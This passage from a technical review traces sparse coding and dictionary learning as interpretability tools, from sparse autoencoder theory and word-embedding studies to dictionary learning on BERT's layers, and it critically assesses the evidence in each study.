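where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and $\hat x$ is the reconstruction. Training minimises

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i a_i$$

over $W$, $c$, $b$ and the atoms together, with some limit on the atoms' length. This is the dictionary-learning objective from the 1990s, except that the weights cannot be negative and have to come from the encoder. The TopK version changes the encoder to

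$$a=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W(x-b)\big)$$

and drops the penalty, leaving only the squared error.

### What a single layer loses

The atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.707, 0.707) illustrate the problem that Gregor and LeCun described. With exact reconstruction, the ideal code for (2, 2) uses only the diagonal atom, so the first atom has weight 0. The ideal code for (2, 0) uses only the first atom, with weight 2. If the encoder's weights equal the atoms, the first unit computes 1 × 2 + 0 × 2 = 2 for (2, 2) and 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2 for (2, 0). Any bias and nonlinearity will then give the same weight for both inputs, so at least one weight must be wrong.

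Separate encoder weights can fix this. With weights (1, −1), the first unit correctly computes 0 for (2, 2) and 2 for (2, 0). If the second unit has weights (−1, 1) and the diagonal unit has weights (1.41, 1.41) and a bias of −2.83, the encoder gives the ideal code for (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). But on (4, 0) the diagonal unit computes 5.66 − 2.83 = 2.83 when it should compute 0, and the reconstruction is (6, 2). On (1, 1) the diagonal unit should be active, but every unit computes 0, so the reconstruction is (0, 0).

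No other choice of weights would fix this. Before the ReLU, each unit is a linear function plus a constant. The point (2, 2) lies halfway between (4, 0) and (0, 4), so a unit's pre-ReLU value there is the average of its values at those two points. If the diagonal unit correctly gives 2.83 on (2, 2), it must give at least 2.83 on either (4, 0) or (0, 4), where the ideal weight is 0.

TopK behaves differently because it compares units with one another. With encoder weights equal to the atoms and $k=1$, it gives the ideal code for every input so far in this example. But an input such as (2, 1) needs two atoms, and with $k=2$ the encoder wrongly keeps a second unit for (2, 0), the diagonal one at 1.41, and reconstructs the input as (3, 1).

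### The gap in theory and in measurements

In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove a theorem about this kind of failure. If there are fewer dimensions than atoms, codes have up to $K\ge2$ nonzero weights, and the dictionary allows an unrestricted solver to recover every such code, then a one-layer ReLU encoder must fail on some of them. The amortisation gap is the shortfall between the encoder's code and the best code that an unrestricted search could find. The name comes from statistics, where "amortised" inference means training one function once and using it for every input.

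In outline, the proof is by contradiction. It assumes a perfect encoder and considers $N$ inputs, each containing a different single atom. Before the ReLU, each input must give its own atom's unit the right value and every other unit a value of at most zero. When two of these inputs are added, both of their units must still have the right values, but one would be too low if either input had given the other's unit a negative value. All the off-target values must therefore be exactly zero, so the $N\times N$ matrix of pre-ReLU values is diagonal, with rank $N$. But the inputs have only $M<N$ dimensions, so the rank cannot exceed $M$.

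The theorem proves that some codes must be wrong, but it doesn't establish how many or how large the errors are. O'Neill and colleagues note that earlier proofs guarantee success on most inputs when the codes are random and the encoder starts close to the true dictionary. The argument does not apply to encoders with several layers, such as LISTA.

One experiment measured the gap between iterative sparse coding and a sparse autoencoder on data generated from 16 known atoms in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. When each method had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, sparse coding scored more than 10% higher in matching the true codes and about 10% higher in matching the true atoms, so the autoencoder's weaker encoder also led to a worse dictionary.

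The results on a language model were more mixed. O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on activations from GPT-2 Small and used GPT-4o to explain 500 features from each. They then tested whether the explanations predicted when the features would be active. The ordinary sparse autoencoder and an iterative method with 100 steps per batch both had median scores of about 0.6 out of 1. An encoder with an extra hidden layer scored 0.83 and also had the lowest reconstruction error. The extra layer seems to have helped, but the iterative method did not, perhaps because (as they acknowledge) they had not tuned it for this scale. A feature can also be predictable without being one that GPT-2 uses. Bricken and colleagues had chosen a simple encoder partly because they worried that a stronger one might extract information that the model itself could not access.

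*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an autoencoder that finds its codes with matching pursuit, a greedy algorithm from 1993. It chooses each atom based on the residual, the part of the input that earlier atoms have not accounted for. This provides the explaining away that a single-layer encoder lacks. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) shows that the original algorithm's guarantees still hold. After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the atom just chosen, and it keeps shrinking as long as any atom overlaps with it.

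In *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), the matching-pursuit autoencoder reconstructed the data best but recovered the true features poorly. The data were artificial activations built from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, and the autoencoders had 4,096 atoms. Packing the same features into fewer dimensions improved the matching-pursuit autoencoder's reconstructions but made its atoms match the features less well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that its more flexible encoder exploits accidental overlaps between features. They also cite a 2025 test by Chanin on real language models that showed the same pattern of good reconstruction and poor scores on other measures.

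This need not contradict the small experiment by O'Neill and colleagues, because their dictionary had room for every true atom and this one had room for only a quarter of the true atoms. With too few atoms, an encoder that is good at reducing error may use the available ones to approximate features that have no atom of their own.

Another measurement from the same benchmark suggests that the encoder's one-layer form is not the main limitation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored how well individual units detected whether a feature was present, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The best autoencoder reached about 0.88, while logistic regression, trained with the correct answers on the most common features, reached 0.97. A logistic regression detector is a weighted sum with a threshold, much like one unit of an ordinary encoder, so suitable weights for detection existed, at least for the common features,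 but unsupervised training did not find them. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) makes a corresponding distinction in explaining the amortisation gap, which closes only if the encoder is both expressive enough and trained well enough.

### Shrinkage and the return of TopK

Part of the error in an L1 autoencoder comes from the L1 penalty itself, not from the encoder's single layer. Even under exact inference, the penalty gave the diagonal atom 2.33 instead of 2.83. The statistician Robert Tibshirani described this shrinkage in his 1996 paper on the lasso, a regression method with the same penalty. In 2024, Wright and Sharkey pointed out that it also occurs in sparse autoencoders and proposed learning a correction factor for each atom. Gao and colleagues credit both sources.

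Gao and colleagues also measured shrinkage on language-model activations. They kept a trained autoencoder's choice of active atoms and recomputed only the weights of those atoms to minimise the reconstruction error. In ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, the weights went up on average, as expected if the penalty had shrunk them. In TopK autoencoders, they changed less and in no consistent direction. Reconstruction improved noticeably in both cases, so the TopK encoder's weights were not optimal either. Recomputing the weights removed only part of the difference in reconstruction error between the two designs, which means that TopK had also chosen better atoms.

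Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million atoms on GPT-4 using TopK, for which they cite Makhzani and Frey in their abstract. They gave the encoder and the dictionary separate weights but set them equal at the start of training. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of units died in some of their experiments. Makhzani and Frey had dealt with dead units by lowering $k$ gradually. Gao and colleagues added a training term that makes dead units model the remaining error, and only 7% of units were dead in their largest autoencoder.

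## Sparse structure in word embeddings, 2012 to 2019

Researchers first applied sparse coding to language by using it on word embeddings, years before anyone tried it on a transformer's activations. In the mid-2010s many researchers used ready-made embeddings from word2vec or GloVe, two programs that process billions of words of text and give each word a vector, usually of 300 numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors.

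People can interpret the distances between these vectors, but not the individual numbers in them. In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) took the GloVe vector for "mathematics", picked out the dimensions with the largest absolute values, and listed the words that scored highest on each. One list was "intelligence, government, foreign, security" and another was "robes, tito, aviation, backward, dioceses".

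The training objectives of both programs depend on inner products between vectors, and rotating all the vectors together changes their coordinates but not their inner products. So even if the space contains meaningful directions, nothing makes them line up with the coordinate axes.

Researchers hoped that sparse codes would have dimensions a person could interpret. Subramanian and colleagues point to psychological studies in which people listed the properties of concepts. Participants named a few characteristic properties of each concept and left out the properties it lacked. Someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its bridges and erratic weather, but not the absence of the Statue of Liberty. A code that described words in the same way would be mostly zeros and have no negative weights.

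### Sparse vectors as better features

In *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models Using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding* (2012), Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell factorised a table of statistics on which words occur together into sparse, non-negative word vectors. One version of the vectors had 300 dimensions, far fewer than the number of words in the vocabulary, so the method compressed the data.

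In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) converted trained word embeddings into longer, sparse vectors. They used dictionary learning with an L1 penalty, applied to word vectors instead of image patches, and added a small penalty on the size of the atoms. They cite Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper for the term "overcomplete". They used dictionaries of 3,000 atoms for 300-dimensional GloVe and word2vec embeddings, 500 atoms for a set of 50-dimensional embeddings, and 960 atoms for a set of 48-dimensional embeddings.

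More than 90% of the weights were zero. For GloVe the figure was 91%, but an average word still used about 270 atoms, almost as many as the 300 numbers in its original vector. With randomly drawn atoms in 300 dimensions, the uniqueness theorem that Bruckstein and colleagues describe covers codes with up to 150 nonzero weights, so it would not guarantee that a code with 270 was unique even if the reconstruction were exact.

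Faruqui and colleagues mainly wanted better input for other language software. They tested the codes on seven benchmarks, such as classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and the average score rose from 71.0 to 75.2 out of 100. A variant that recorded only whether each atom was active scored another 0.6 points higher. Performance also improved with dictionary size, up to ten times the original dimension, so part of the gain may come from giving a simple classifier more inputs.

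### The word-intrusion test

To test whether people could interpret a dimension, Murphy's group and several later ones used word intrusion, which Chang and colleagues had introduced for topic models in 2009. The experimenter ranks the vocabulary along one dimension, takes the top four words and adds an intruder from the bottom half of the ranking. A judge sees the five words in random order and has to pick the intruder. Faruqui and colleagues also required the intruder to rank in the top tenth of some other dimension. In one of their questions, "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the intruder is "identity". A judge who guesses will be right 20% of the time.

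The three judges found the intruder in 57% of questions for the original embeddings and 71% for the sparse codes. Faruqui and colleagues describe this increase as a rise in agreement between the judges, but agreement rose only from 70% to 77%.

Subramanian and colleagues instead trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,000 hidden units on the vectors of 15,000 common words. They call it a k-sparse autoencoder, but it does not use Makhzani and Frey's rule of keeping the *k* largest values. It has two penalties. The first applies to any unit whose average activation over the vocabulary exceeds 0.15. The second is meant to address Makhzani and Frey's objection to relying on averages. It adds *z*(1 − *z*) for each activation *z*, which the network keeps between 0 and 1, so the second penalty is zero only when every unit is fully off or fully on. Subramanian and colleagues also tried an L1 penalty,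 but it produced less coherent dimensions for the same reconstruction error.

On their version of the intrusion test, the autoencoder's dimensions scored 68% for GloVe and 75% for word2vec, while Faruqui and colleagues' method scored 28% and 42%. Adly Templeton, later a lead author of *Towards Monosemanticity*, repeated the comparison in *Word Equations* (2020) and got 77% for Faruqui and colleagues' method. Templeton's own method used the vectors of 3,000 real words, plus a few for grammatical properties, as its atoms instead of learning them, so every dimension came with a label. For example, "carbon" became 0.79 "nitrogen" plus 0.3 "fossil" plus smaller terms. Some of the questions showed judges the label as a hint.

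| Test | Embeddings | Original vectors | Faruqui and colleagues' method | Tester's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues | four sets, pooled | 57% | 71% | (same) |
| Subramanian and colleagues | GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| Subramanian and colleagues | word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |
| Templeton | fastText | 31% | 77% | 80%, or 84% with hints |

The same method's scores ranged from 28% to 77%, but the tests differed in several ways. Faruqui and colleagues examined the 25 dimensions with the highest variance in each set of vectors, which may explain why even their dense vectors did well. The later tests did not favour high-variance dimensions. Subramanian and colleagues gave the rival method 1,000 atoms instead of 3,000, and they had tuned their own autoencoder on an automatic measure of coherence that tracks human judgements. Templeton used 3,000 atoms, included only common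 lower-case words and let the intruder be any word from the bottom half of the ranking. It seems safe to conclude that sparse codes beat dense vectors, since they did so in all four rows, but the differences between tests make the table poor evidence about which sparse method is best.

A dimension can also pass the test too easily, because the judges see only its top four words. Those may be near-synonyms even if the words ranked below them have nothing in common. A readable dimension is also not necessarily useful. When Subramanian and colleagues used 2,000 or more hidden units, the dimensions became more coherent but the codes did much worse on other language tasks. They note the extreme case of a separate dimension for every word in the vocabulary, which would be easy to read but contain no information about how words are related.

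### Word senses as a weighted sum

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, a paper they published in final form in 2018, made a stronger claim, about what an ordinary embedding already contains. "Tie" can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something. Imagine labelling every occurrence in the training text by hand as tie1, tie2 or tie3, and training a separate vector for each. Arora and colleagues call the following the linearity assertion:

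$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{tie1}} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{tie2}} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{tie3}}$$

with no negative weights. In their phrase, the senses lie in "linear superposition" in the word's vector. This is not obvious, because word2vec and GloVe find their vectors by a complicated nonlinear optimisation, and nobody tells them that "tie" has senses.

The explanation rests on a simplified model of how text comes about. At each point in a text there is a vector $c$, called the discourse, which represents what the text is about at that moment. The model draws $c$ from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with covariance $\Sigma$ and then draws a window of $n$ nearby words independently, with

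$$\Pr[w \mid c] \propto \exp(c \cdot v_w)$$

A word is therefore likely when its vector points in roughly the same direction as the discourse vector $c$. The model does not use word order or grammar. It also assumes that the constant that makes these probabilities add up to one depends on the length of $c$ and hardly at all on its direction.

From this, Arora and colleagues derive a relation between a word's vector and its contexts. Suppose you know only that $w$ occurred. The average discourse given that fact is $(\Sigma^{-1}+2I)^{-1}v_w$, a fixed matrix times the word's vector. If you know the whole window, the average discourse is $(\Sigma^{-1}+2nI)^{-1}$ times the sum of the window's word vectors. Averaging this second estimate over all windows that contain $w$ must give the first one, by the ordinary rules of probability. Solving for $v_w$ gives

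$$v_w \approx A\,u_w, \qquad A = n(\Sigma^{-1}+2I)(\Sigma^{-1}+2nI)^{-1}$$

where $u_w$ is the average word vector in windows around $w$. The matrix $A$ is the same for every word.

The linearity assertion follows almost at once. The windows around "tie" are the windows around tie1, tie2 and tie3 put together, so their average is a weighted average of the three separate averages, and multiplying by $A$ preserves this. For a word with two senses that occur $f_1$ and $f_2$ times,

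$$v_w \approx \frac{f_1}{f_1+f_2}\,v_{s_1} + \frac{f_2}{f_1+f_2}\,v_{s_2}$$

If "tie" meant clothing in 700 occurrences and a drawn match in 300, its vector would be 0.7 times the clothing vector plus 0.3 times the match vector.

In this argument, a word's senses add together because a single vector represents every occurrence of the word. This would happen even with enough dimensions for every sense, whereas the superposition hypothesis attributes mixing to a shortage of dimensions.

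In one of several tests of the theory, Arora and colleagues fitted $A$ on two thirds of the vocabulary and predicted the GloVe vectors of the other third from their contexts. The cosine similarity between predicted and actual vectors, where 1 means the same direction, averaged about 0.95 with $A$ and about 0.58 without it.

They tested the weighted sum directly by making artificial ambiguous words. They picked pairs of unrelated words, replaced both words in each pair with a single invented token throughout the text, and trained a vector for the token. With ten pairs, the trained GloVe vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the weighted sums that the theory predicts. With 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary, the average was 0.77. The experiment confirms the weighted sum for words with exactly two distinct senses, but it doesn't show that the senses of natural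 words separate as clearly.

For natural words they used WordNet, a hand-built dictionary database. They computed a vector for each sense from its definition and example sentences, then measured how close a word's own vector lay to the subspace spanned by its senses. The average cosine was 0.72 for GloVe and 0.73 for word2vec. A random vector in 300 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.1 with a three-dimensional subspace. This baseline is easy to beat, because a text about any sense of "tie" will have something in common with the contexts in which "tie" appears. A harder test would check whether a word's vector lies closer to its own senses than to those of other words.

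### Atoms of discourse

Even if the vector for "tie" is a sum of vectors for its senses, those senses cannot be recovered from that vector alone, because any vector can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues therefore applied sparse coding to the whole vocabulary at once, citing Olshausen and Field. The clothing sense of "tie" occurs in the same discourses as "shoe" and "jacket", so a direction for clothing should help to reconstruct all three vectors.

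They ran K-SVD on 300-dimensional vectors trained on Wikipedia, with about 2,000 atoms and at most five per word. They called the results atoms of discourse. Each atom is a direction in the same space as the words, so one can read it by listing the nearest words. One atom had "membrane", "mitochondria" and "cytosol" nearby, and another had "orchestra", "philharmonic" and "conductor". For "tie", the five atoms were close to these words:

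- trousers, blouse, waistcoat
- season, teams, winning
- scoreline, goalless, equaliser
- wires, cables, wiring
- operatic, soprano, mezzo

The opera atom is a mistake, and Arora and colleagues say that the last atom or two are often wrong. When they allowed more than five atoms per word, the extra weights were small and many of the extra atoms did not correspond to any sense. When they allowed negative weights, most of the weights were still positive, as expected if they reflect how often a word occurs in each kind of discourse.

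Arora and colleagues chose the number of atoms by running the algorithm several times from different random starting points. A large fraction of the atoms in one run had a very close match in another, and merging the runs without duplicates gave a dictionary of about the same size. The uniqueness theorems motivate this kind of check, which is better evidence that the atoms reflect the data than any list of nearby words. However, about 100 atoms seemed to have no meaning, because they were close to no words or were part of very many. Arora and colleagues suspect that these atoms compensate for grammar and common function words, which their model of text leaves out.

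### Matching senses against human judges

Arora and colleagues devised a test of the recovered senses called the police lineup. They chose 200 ambiguous words with 704 senses in WordNet, and college students described each sense with eight related words. For example, they described one sense of "bat" as "navigate nocturnal mouse wing cave sonic fly dark". The person or program taking the test sees a word and 20 such descriptions, some for senses of that word and the rest for senses of other words, and must pick out the ones that belong to the word.

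The program chose four of 20 descriptions for each word. On average, 65% of its choices were correct (precision), and it found 75% of the true senses (recall). Random choices would be correct about 18% of the time, because a word has 3.5 true senses on average. Graduate students took the same test, and the program did about as well as the non-native speakers who had used English for seven to ten years. Precision fell by 25 points and recall by 28 when Murphy and colleagues' 2012 vectors replaced the Wikipedia ones.

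This is good evidence that ordinary word vectors contain information about separate senses, since the false descriptions were real senses of other words. It is weaker evidence for the atoms themselves, which Arora and colleagues found too coarse to use alone because WordNet has far more senses than there are atoms. Their program therefore scored each description by its similarity to both an atom and the word's original vector. On another benchmark, which tests how well a method judges the similarity of two words in given sentences, the method scored 0.652, just behind the 0.657 of an older method that trained a new vector for every sense.

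### What is in "apple"

In *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), including Olshausen, used dictionary learning mainly to inspect word embeddings. They learned 1,000 atoms, which they called word factors, for 300-dimensional vectors. They used FISTA to find non-negative codes, with an L1 penalty of 0.5. Unlike Arora and colleagues, they set no maximum number of atoms per word, reasoning that words differ in how many components they have. Training took two to three hours on one graphics card.

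To name an atom, they listed the words with the largest weights on it, giving more influence to common words, and looked for what those words shared. The words for atom 296 began "ipad, iphone, ios, itunes, apple, android", and they named it "mobile&IT". Atom 582, with "fruit, fruits, pears, oranges, apples", became "fruit". They could not identify a meaning for just under 10% of the atoms. The "apple" example that Yun and colleagues quote comes from this work, and in full it reads:

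$$\text{apple} = 0.09\,\text{dessert} + 0.11\,\text{organism} + 0.16\,\text{fruit} + 0.22\,\text{mobile\&IT} + 0.42\,\text{other}$$

The five numbers add up to 1. Zhang and colleagues' atoms have length one, and positive weights that add up to 1 on such atoms cannot produce a vector longer than 1. Their word vectors have an average length of about 7.2, so unless the vector for "apple" is unusually short, the five numbers are shares of the total weight and not the weights themselves.

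"Other" combines all the remaining atoms in the code, which Zhang and colleagues left out of their picture for lack of space. The four named atoms account for 58% of the total, and "other" has a larger share than any one of them. The atoms don't correspond one to one with senses. Most people would say that "apple" has two main senses, the fruit and the company. The company has one atom, with a share of 22%, while "fruit", "organism" and "dessert" describe three aspects of the fruit and have a combined share of 36%. A dictionary of a different size might well divide the word differently.

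Some surprising codes reflected the training text. In vectors trained on a broad sample of web pages, "king" had a sizeable "bedding" component because shops sell king-size beds. The component was missing from vectors trained only on Wikipedia, where "king" occurred more than 30 times as often with words about royalty as with words about bedding. In vectors from fastText, a program that also uses parts of words, "sing" had far too large a "present tense" component because it ends in "ing".

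Zhang and colleagues also found that adding four times the "female" atom to the vector for "king" gave a vector whose nearest word was "queen", and adding four times the "vehicle" atom to "hospital" gave "ambulance". On a standard set of analogy questions, accuracy with GloVe rose from 72.7% to 78.0% when they required the answer to have more of the relevant group of atoms than the words in the opposite category. The comparison somewhat favors their method, because the added rule requires knowing which relation each set of questions tests.

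### From words to faces and captions

Word2vec and GloVe are shallow models. In *Decoding The Thought Vector*, Goh (2016) asked whether deeper networks contained the sparse structure that Arora and colleagues had found in word vectors. Goh studied networks with an encoder, which compresses an input into a single vector, and a decoder, which turns that vector into an output. Goh collected these vectors for the training data, learned a dictionary with K-SVD, and found the sparse codes with orthogonal matching pursuit.

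One network compressed and reconstructed photographs of faces. Its atoms corresponded to attributes such as head angle, facial hair, lighting and expression, and adding an atom to a photograph's vector before decoding changed that attribute in the image. The other network, NeuralTalk2, wrote captions for photographs. Its caption for one picture omitted some Lego figures, but the code for that picture contained a "keyboard" atom and a "skateboarder" atom. The encoder had apparently represented the figures as skateboarders, and the decoder had left them out.

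Goh's evidence consists of selected examples that Goh labelled, with no measure of how many atoms made sense. Some atoms did not behave as labelled. One that seemed to count up to four also turned aeroplanes into knives, which Goh could not explain. Still, Goh changed a vector inside a trained network and observed what the network then did, and the work on word embeddings included no equivalent experiment. One of Goh's closing questions is whether sparse structure exists at every level of a network or only at the narrow point between encoder and decoder.

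### One vector for every occurrence

A word embedding is a table with one vector per word, which describes how people use the word across the whole training text. The vector for "apple" therefore still has its 22% of "mobile&IT" in the sentence "She peeled the apple". A transformer computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word, so it can use the surrounding words to favour one sense over another. If its vectors are also sums of several components, there must be a reason other than averaging over contexts. The table also has no layers, so it can't be used to study how a network builds up a feature in stages.

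Vocabulary size also limits the amount of data available from word embeddings, a limit that does not apply to transformers. Subramanian and colleagues had 15,000 training vectors, and Templeton used the 30,000 most common words.

Most of the tests also did not show whether any network uses the directions. Faruqui and colleagues, Subramanian and colleagues, and Templeton all trained new classifiers on their sparse codes. The results show that the codes contain useful information, but a new classifier can use information that an existing network does not use. Zhang and colleagues' arithmetic tests the geometry of the embedding table, which contains no further computation for an atom to affect.

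Sparse codes also lose information. When Templeton rebuilt the original vectors from codes with an average of 20 nonzero weights, accuracy on analogy questions fell from 88% to 33%. With 127 nonzero weights, it fell only to 83%. The information lost from the short codes evidently matters for some purposes, even when the codes are easy to read.

Zhang and colleagues named the lack of sentence context as a limitation of their work and suggested applying dictionary learning to transformers next. They reported, without giving numbers, that their method also worked on several transformer models in preliminary experiments. Two of them, Chen and Olshausen, later co-wrote the 2021 paper on BERT.

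## Dictionary learning on transformer activations before 2022

In March 2021, Zeyu Yun (first author), Chen, Olshausen and Yann LeCun published the transformer study that Zhang and colleagues had suggested in 2019. Other researchers had already computed sparse codes for the vectors that language models produce for words in context, mostly to distinguish word senses.

### Word senses and groups of neurons

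Word-sense disambiguation is the task of deciding which sense of a word a particular sentence uses. *Sparse associative memory based on contextual code learning for disambiguating word senses* (November 2019) described a system for this task that turned a pretrained language model's vectors into sparse binary codes and stored them in an associative memory, a network that recalls stored patterns. The system was meant to save memory and make the codes easier to interpret without losing accuracy. Its method is related to the one described so far but differs from it, because a binary code doesn't record how strongly a component is present. The system did not use BERT, and the paper's conclusion lists doing so as future work.

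In *Sparsity Makes Sense* (2020), Gábor Berend applied dictionary learning to BERT. Berend learned an overcomplete dictionary and used it to compute a sparse code for each word in context, then used text with hand-labelled senses to find which dictionary atoms tended to be active with which sense. To disambiguate a new word occurrence, the program added up these associations over the active atoms and chose the sense with the highest total. Its combined F-score on five standard benchmarks was 78.8, and Berend reported a significant improvement over the original dense vectors.

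In *Interfaces for Explaining Transformer Language Models* (December 2020), Alammar analysed neurons instead of word vectors, using non-negative matrix factorisation. This method approximates a table of activations, with one row per neuron and one column per token, as the product of two smaller tables without negative numbers. One gives each neuron's share in each component, and the other gives each component's strength at each token. In one interactive example, four components corresponded to four groups of neurons, each associated with generating a certain type of token. With four components summarising thousands of neurons, the method could not have revealed more features than neurons. It also has no explicit sparsity penalty.

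Before Yun and colleagues published their 2021 paper, Berend had learned an overcomplete sparse dictionary from BERT's vectors, and Alammar had split a GPT-style model's activations into components for people to explore. The paper's contribution was to fit one dictionary to many layers at once and interpret its atoms as a description of what BERT represents at each depth. Berend used atoms to improve disambiguation and tested the result by its accuracy. Yun and colleagues treated the atoms themselves as the result, which made success harder to define.

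### One dictionary for all the layers

Because BERT's layers add to a residual stream, the vector at layer 6 still contains contributions from layers 1 to 5. Yun and colleagues inferred that the same atoms should be useful at every depth. They pooled the output vectors of BERT's layers and learned a single dictionary from them, without changing BERT. A shared dictionary lets researchers follow one atom through the network without having to work out which atoms correspond across separate dictionaries for each layer.

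For each vector, they found the non-negative weights that minimise half the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the L1 sum. They tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.03 to 3 and settled on 0.27. Although LeCun had helped develop trained encoders for this problem, they used the iterative solver FISTA. They ran 1,000 iterations per batch but note that 300 are usually enough.

With the codes fixed, they took one step to improve the atoms, whose length could not exceed 1. Common words would dominate this step, since "the" turns up far more often in a random batch than "pipeline" does. They therefore gave each vector a weight that falls with the frequency $f$ of its token. In effect, the atoms minimise

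$$\sum_n \frac{1}{f_n}\Big\|x_n-\sum_i a_{n,i}\,d_i\Big\|^2$$

A word that occurs 10,000 times then has the same total influence as a word that occurs once. (The printed formula attaches the frequency weights to the codes, which doesn't fit the dimensions of the matrices. Attaching them to the error matches the stated purpose.)

Training ran for 200,000 steps on batches of 200 vectors, or 40 million vectors if none were repeated. That is about 2,700 times as many as Subramanian and colleagues had, and 1/200 as many as Bricken and colleagues used in 2023. Training took roughly two days on one Nvidia 1080 Ti, a gaming graphics card.

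### Following an atom through the network

Yun and colleagues computed an importance score for each atom at each layer of BERT to see where the atom matters. The score is the average of the atom's 1,000 largest weights at that layer, so it measures how strongly the atom can be active more than how often. An atom active on 1,000 tokens can score as high as one active on a million.

The scores formed smooth curves when plotted against depth. Some peaked in the early layers and then declined slowly, while others rose and peaked late. Yun and colleagues interpreted the slow decline as a sign that BERT acquires a feature early and carries it to the end, with less and less weight as other features are added. The architecture would produce some of this smoothness anyway, because neighbouring layers have similar vectors and BERT rescales the vector after every addition, which dilutes what was there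 before. But the same plots for single coordinates of BERT's vectors showed no clear pattern, so the atoms seem to capture something that the coordinates don't.

They sorted the atoms into three levels. Low-level atoms peak early and usually correspond to one sense of a word, such as "left" meaning "departed" or "mind" as a noun. A few cover a group of related words. The examples for atom 47, which they labelled "plants", include "tree", "trees" and "plant". BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, so unless the dictionary was very large, most word senses cannot have had their own atom.

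Mid-level atoms capture patterns within a sentence, such as a measurement followed by its conversion in brackets. High-level atoms depend on longer stretches of text. The curves for these two levels look alike, so Yun and colleagues had to read the examples and separate the atoms by hand.

A list of top examples is hard to interpret when the relevant words may be anywhere in a long passage. For the high-level atoms they therefore used LIME, a general tool for explaining a model's output by varying its input. It worked as follows:

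1. Make many copies of the passage and replace random tokens in each with a marker for unknown words.
2. Run BERT on every copy and compute the atom's weight at the position of interest.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts this weight from which tokens remain, with more influence for copies close to the original.
4. Keep the tokens with the largest coefficients and repeat the procedure using only those.

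If hiding a birth date reliably lowers the atom's weight, the date gets a large positive coefficient. A negative coefficient means hiding the word raises the atom's weight.

The important words for atom 322 were dates of birth, names, family relations and careers, and its examples all came from the openings of biographies. Atom 297 responded to repetition. In one passage the song title "can't get you out of my head" occurs twice, and in another a phrase about airline passengers occurs three times. Yun and colleagues suggest that BERT detects nearly identical vectors at layer 10 whatever their content, but they did not examine how it might do so. Other high-level atoms look more like topics, such as war and music production.

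Many of these patterns are conventions of Wikipedia articles. The passages contain Wikipedia's heading marks, and many cover football seasons, warship dimensions and album reviews. BERT's training data included Wikipedia, so the model may well have learned to represent the start of a Wikipedia biography. A dictionary learned from conversations or computer code might look quite different, since Zhang and colleagues' word factors also depended on the training text.

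### The evidence for the labels

The most precise test concerns atom 30, the one for "left". Yun and colleagues took every sentence containing "left" from the Brown corpus, a collection of English texts with parts of speech labelled by hand. At layer 0, the atom was equally active on average when "left" was a verb ("she left") and when it was not ("the left wing"). If layer 0 means BERT's input vectors, which don't yet depend on the neighbouring words, the atom could hardly have distinguished the two uses there. A difference appeared at layer 2, and by layer 4 the atom's weight alone almost separated the two groups.

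They then fitted a logistic regression to that single number, which amounts to choosing a threshold, and compared it with two taggers:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard perceptron tagger | 92.7% | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| BERT fine-tuned for tagging | 97.5% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Weight of atom 30 at layer 4 | 97.2% | 95.8% | 96.5% |

One number from an unsupervised dictionary does impressively well here. Its 0.2-point lead over fine-tuned BERT means less, because the taggers have to handle every word and many parts of speech, while this threshold only has to separate two uses of one word. Choosing the threshold also required labelled examples. A comparison with the best single coordinate of BERT's vectors, or with a classifier that could use all 768, would have been more informative. Without it, the result shows that the atom distinguishes the two uses, but not that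 dictionary learning was needed to find that distinction. The result also covers only one word, which the researchers picked after noticing that the atom's top examples were all verbs.

They labeled each of ten mid-level atoms based on examples, then counted how many of the top 200 activations at each layer fit the label. Seven of the ten atoms are below.

| Label | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
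|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit conversion in brackets | 0% | 0% | 64.5% | 95.5% |
| Consecutive years, as in sports seasons | 0% | 100% | 85% | 95.5% |
| Someone's career and name, with a paraphrase | 15.5% | 99% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Institution with its abbreviation | 0% | 15.5% | 39% | 63% |
| Something unfortunate happened | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Time span in years | 97% | 95.5% | 96.5% | 95.5% |
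| US place, as "city, state" | 51.5% | 91.5% | 91% | 77.5% |

At layer 10, eight of the ten labels fitted at least 95% of the top activations. But Yun and colleagues wrote the labels and did the counting themselves, and the label "something unfortunate happened" is vague enough that a generous judge could accept doubtful examples. They also counted only the strongest activations, so, as with the word-intrusion test, an atom can do well even if its weaker activations have no common theme.

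The top examples also overlap. Among the 15 that Yun and colleagues print for "African names" at layer 10, six mention the same person, Mwanga, and several are the same passage cut at a slightly different point. The 200 activations used for each percentage are therefore fewer than 200 independent cases. Some labels fit loosely even in the printed examples. The examples for "male name" include a species of mushroom and a dinosaur, and the examples for "park" as a name include "theme park guests". In the first version of the paper, Yun and colleagues described all the top words for their low-level examples as having a single sense. In the revised version, they changed this to "nearly all" and noted "light" as an exception.

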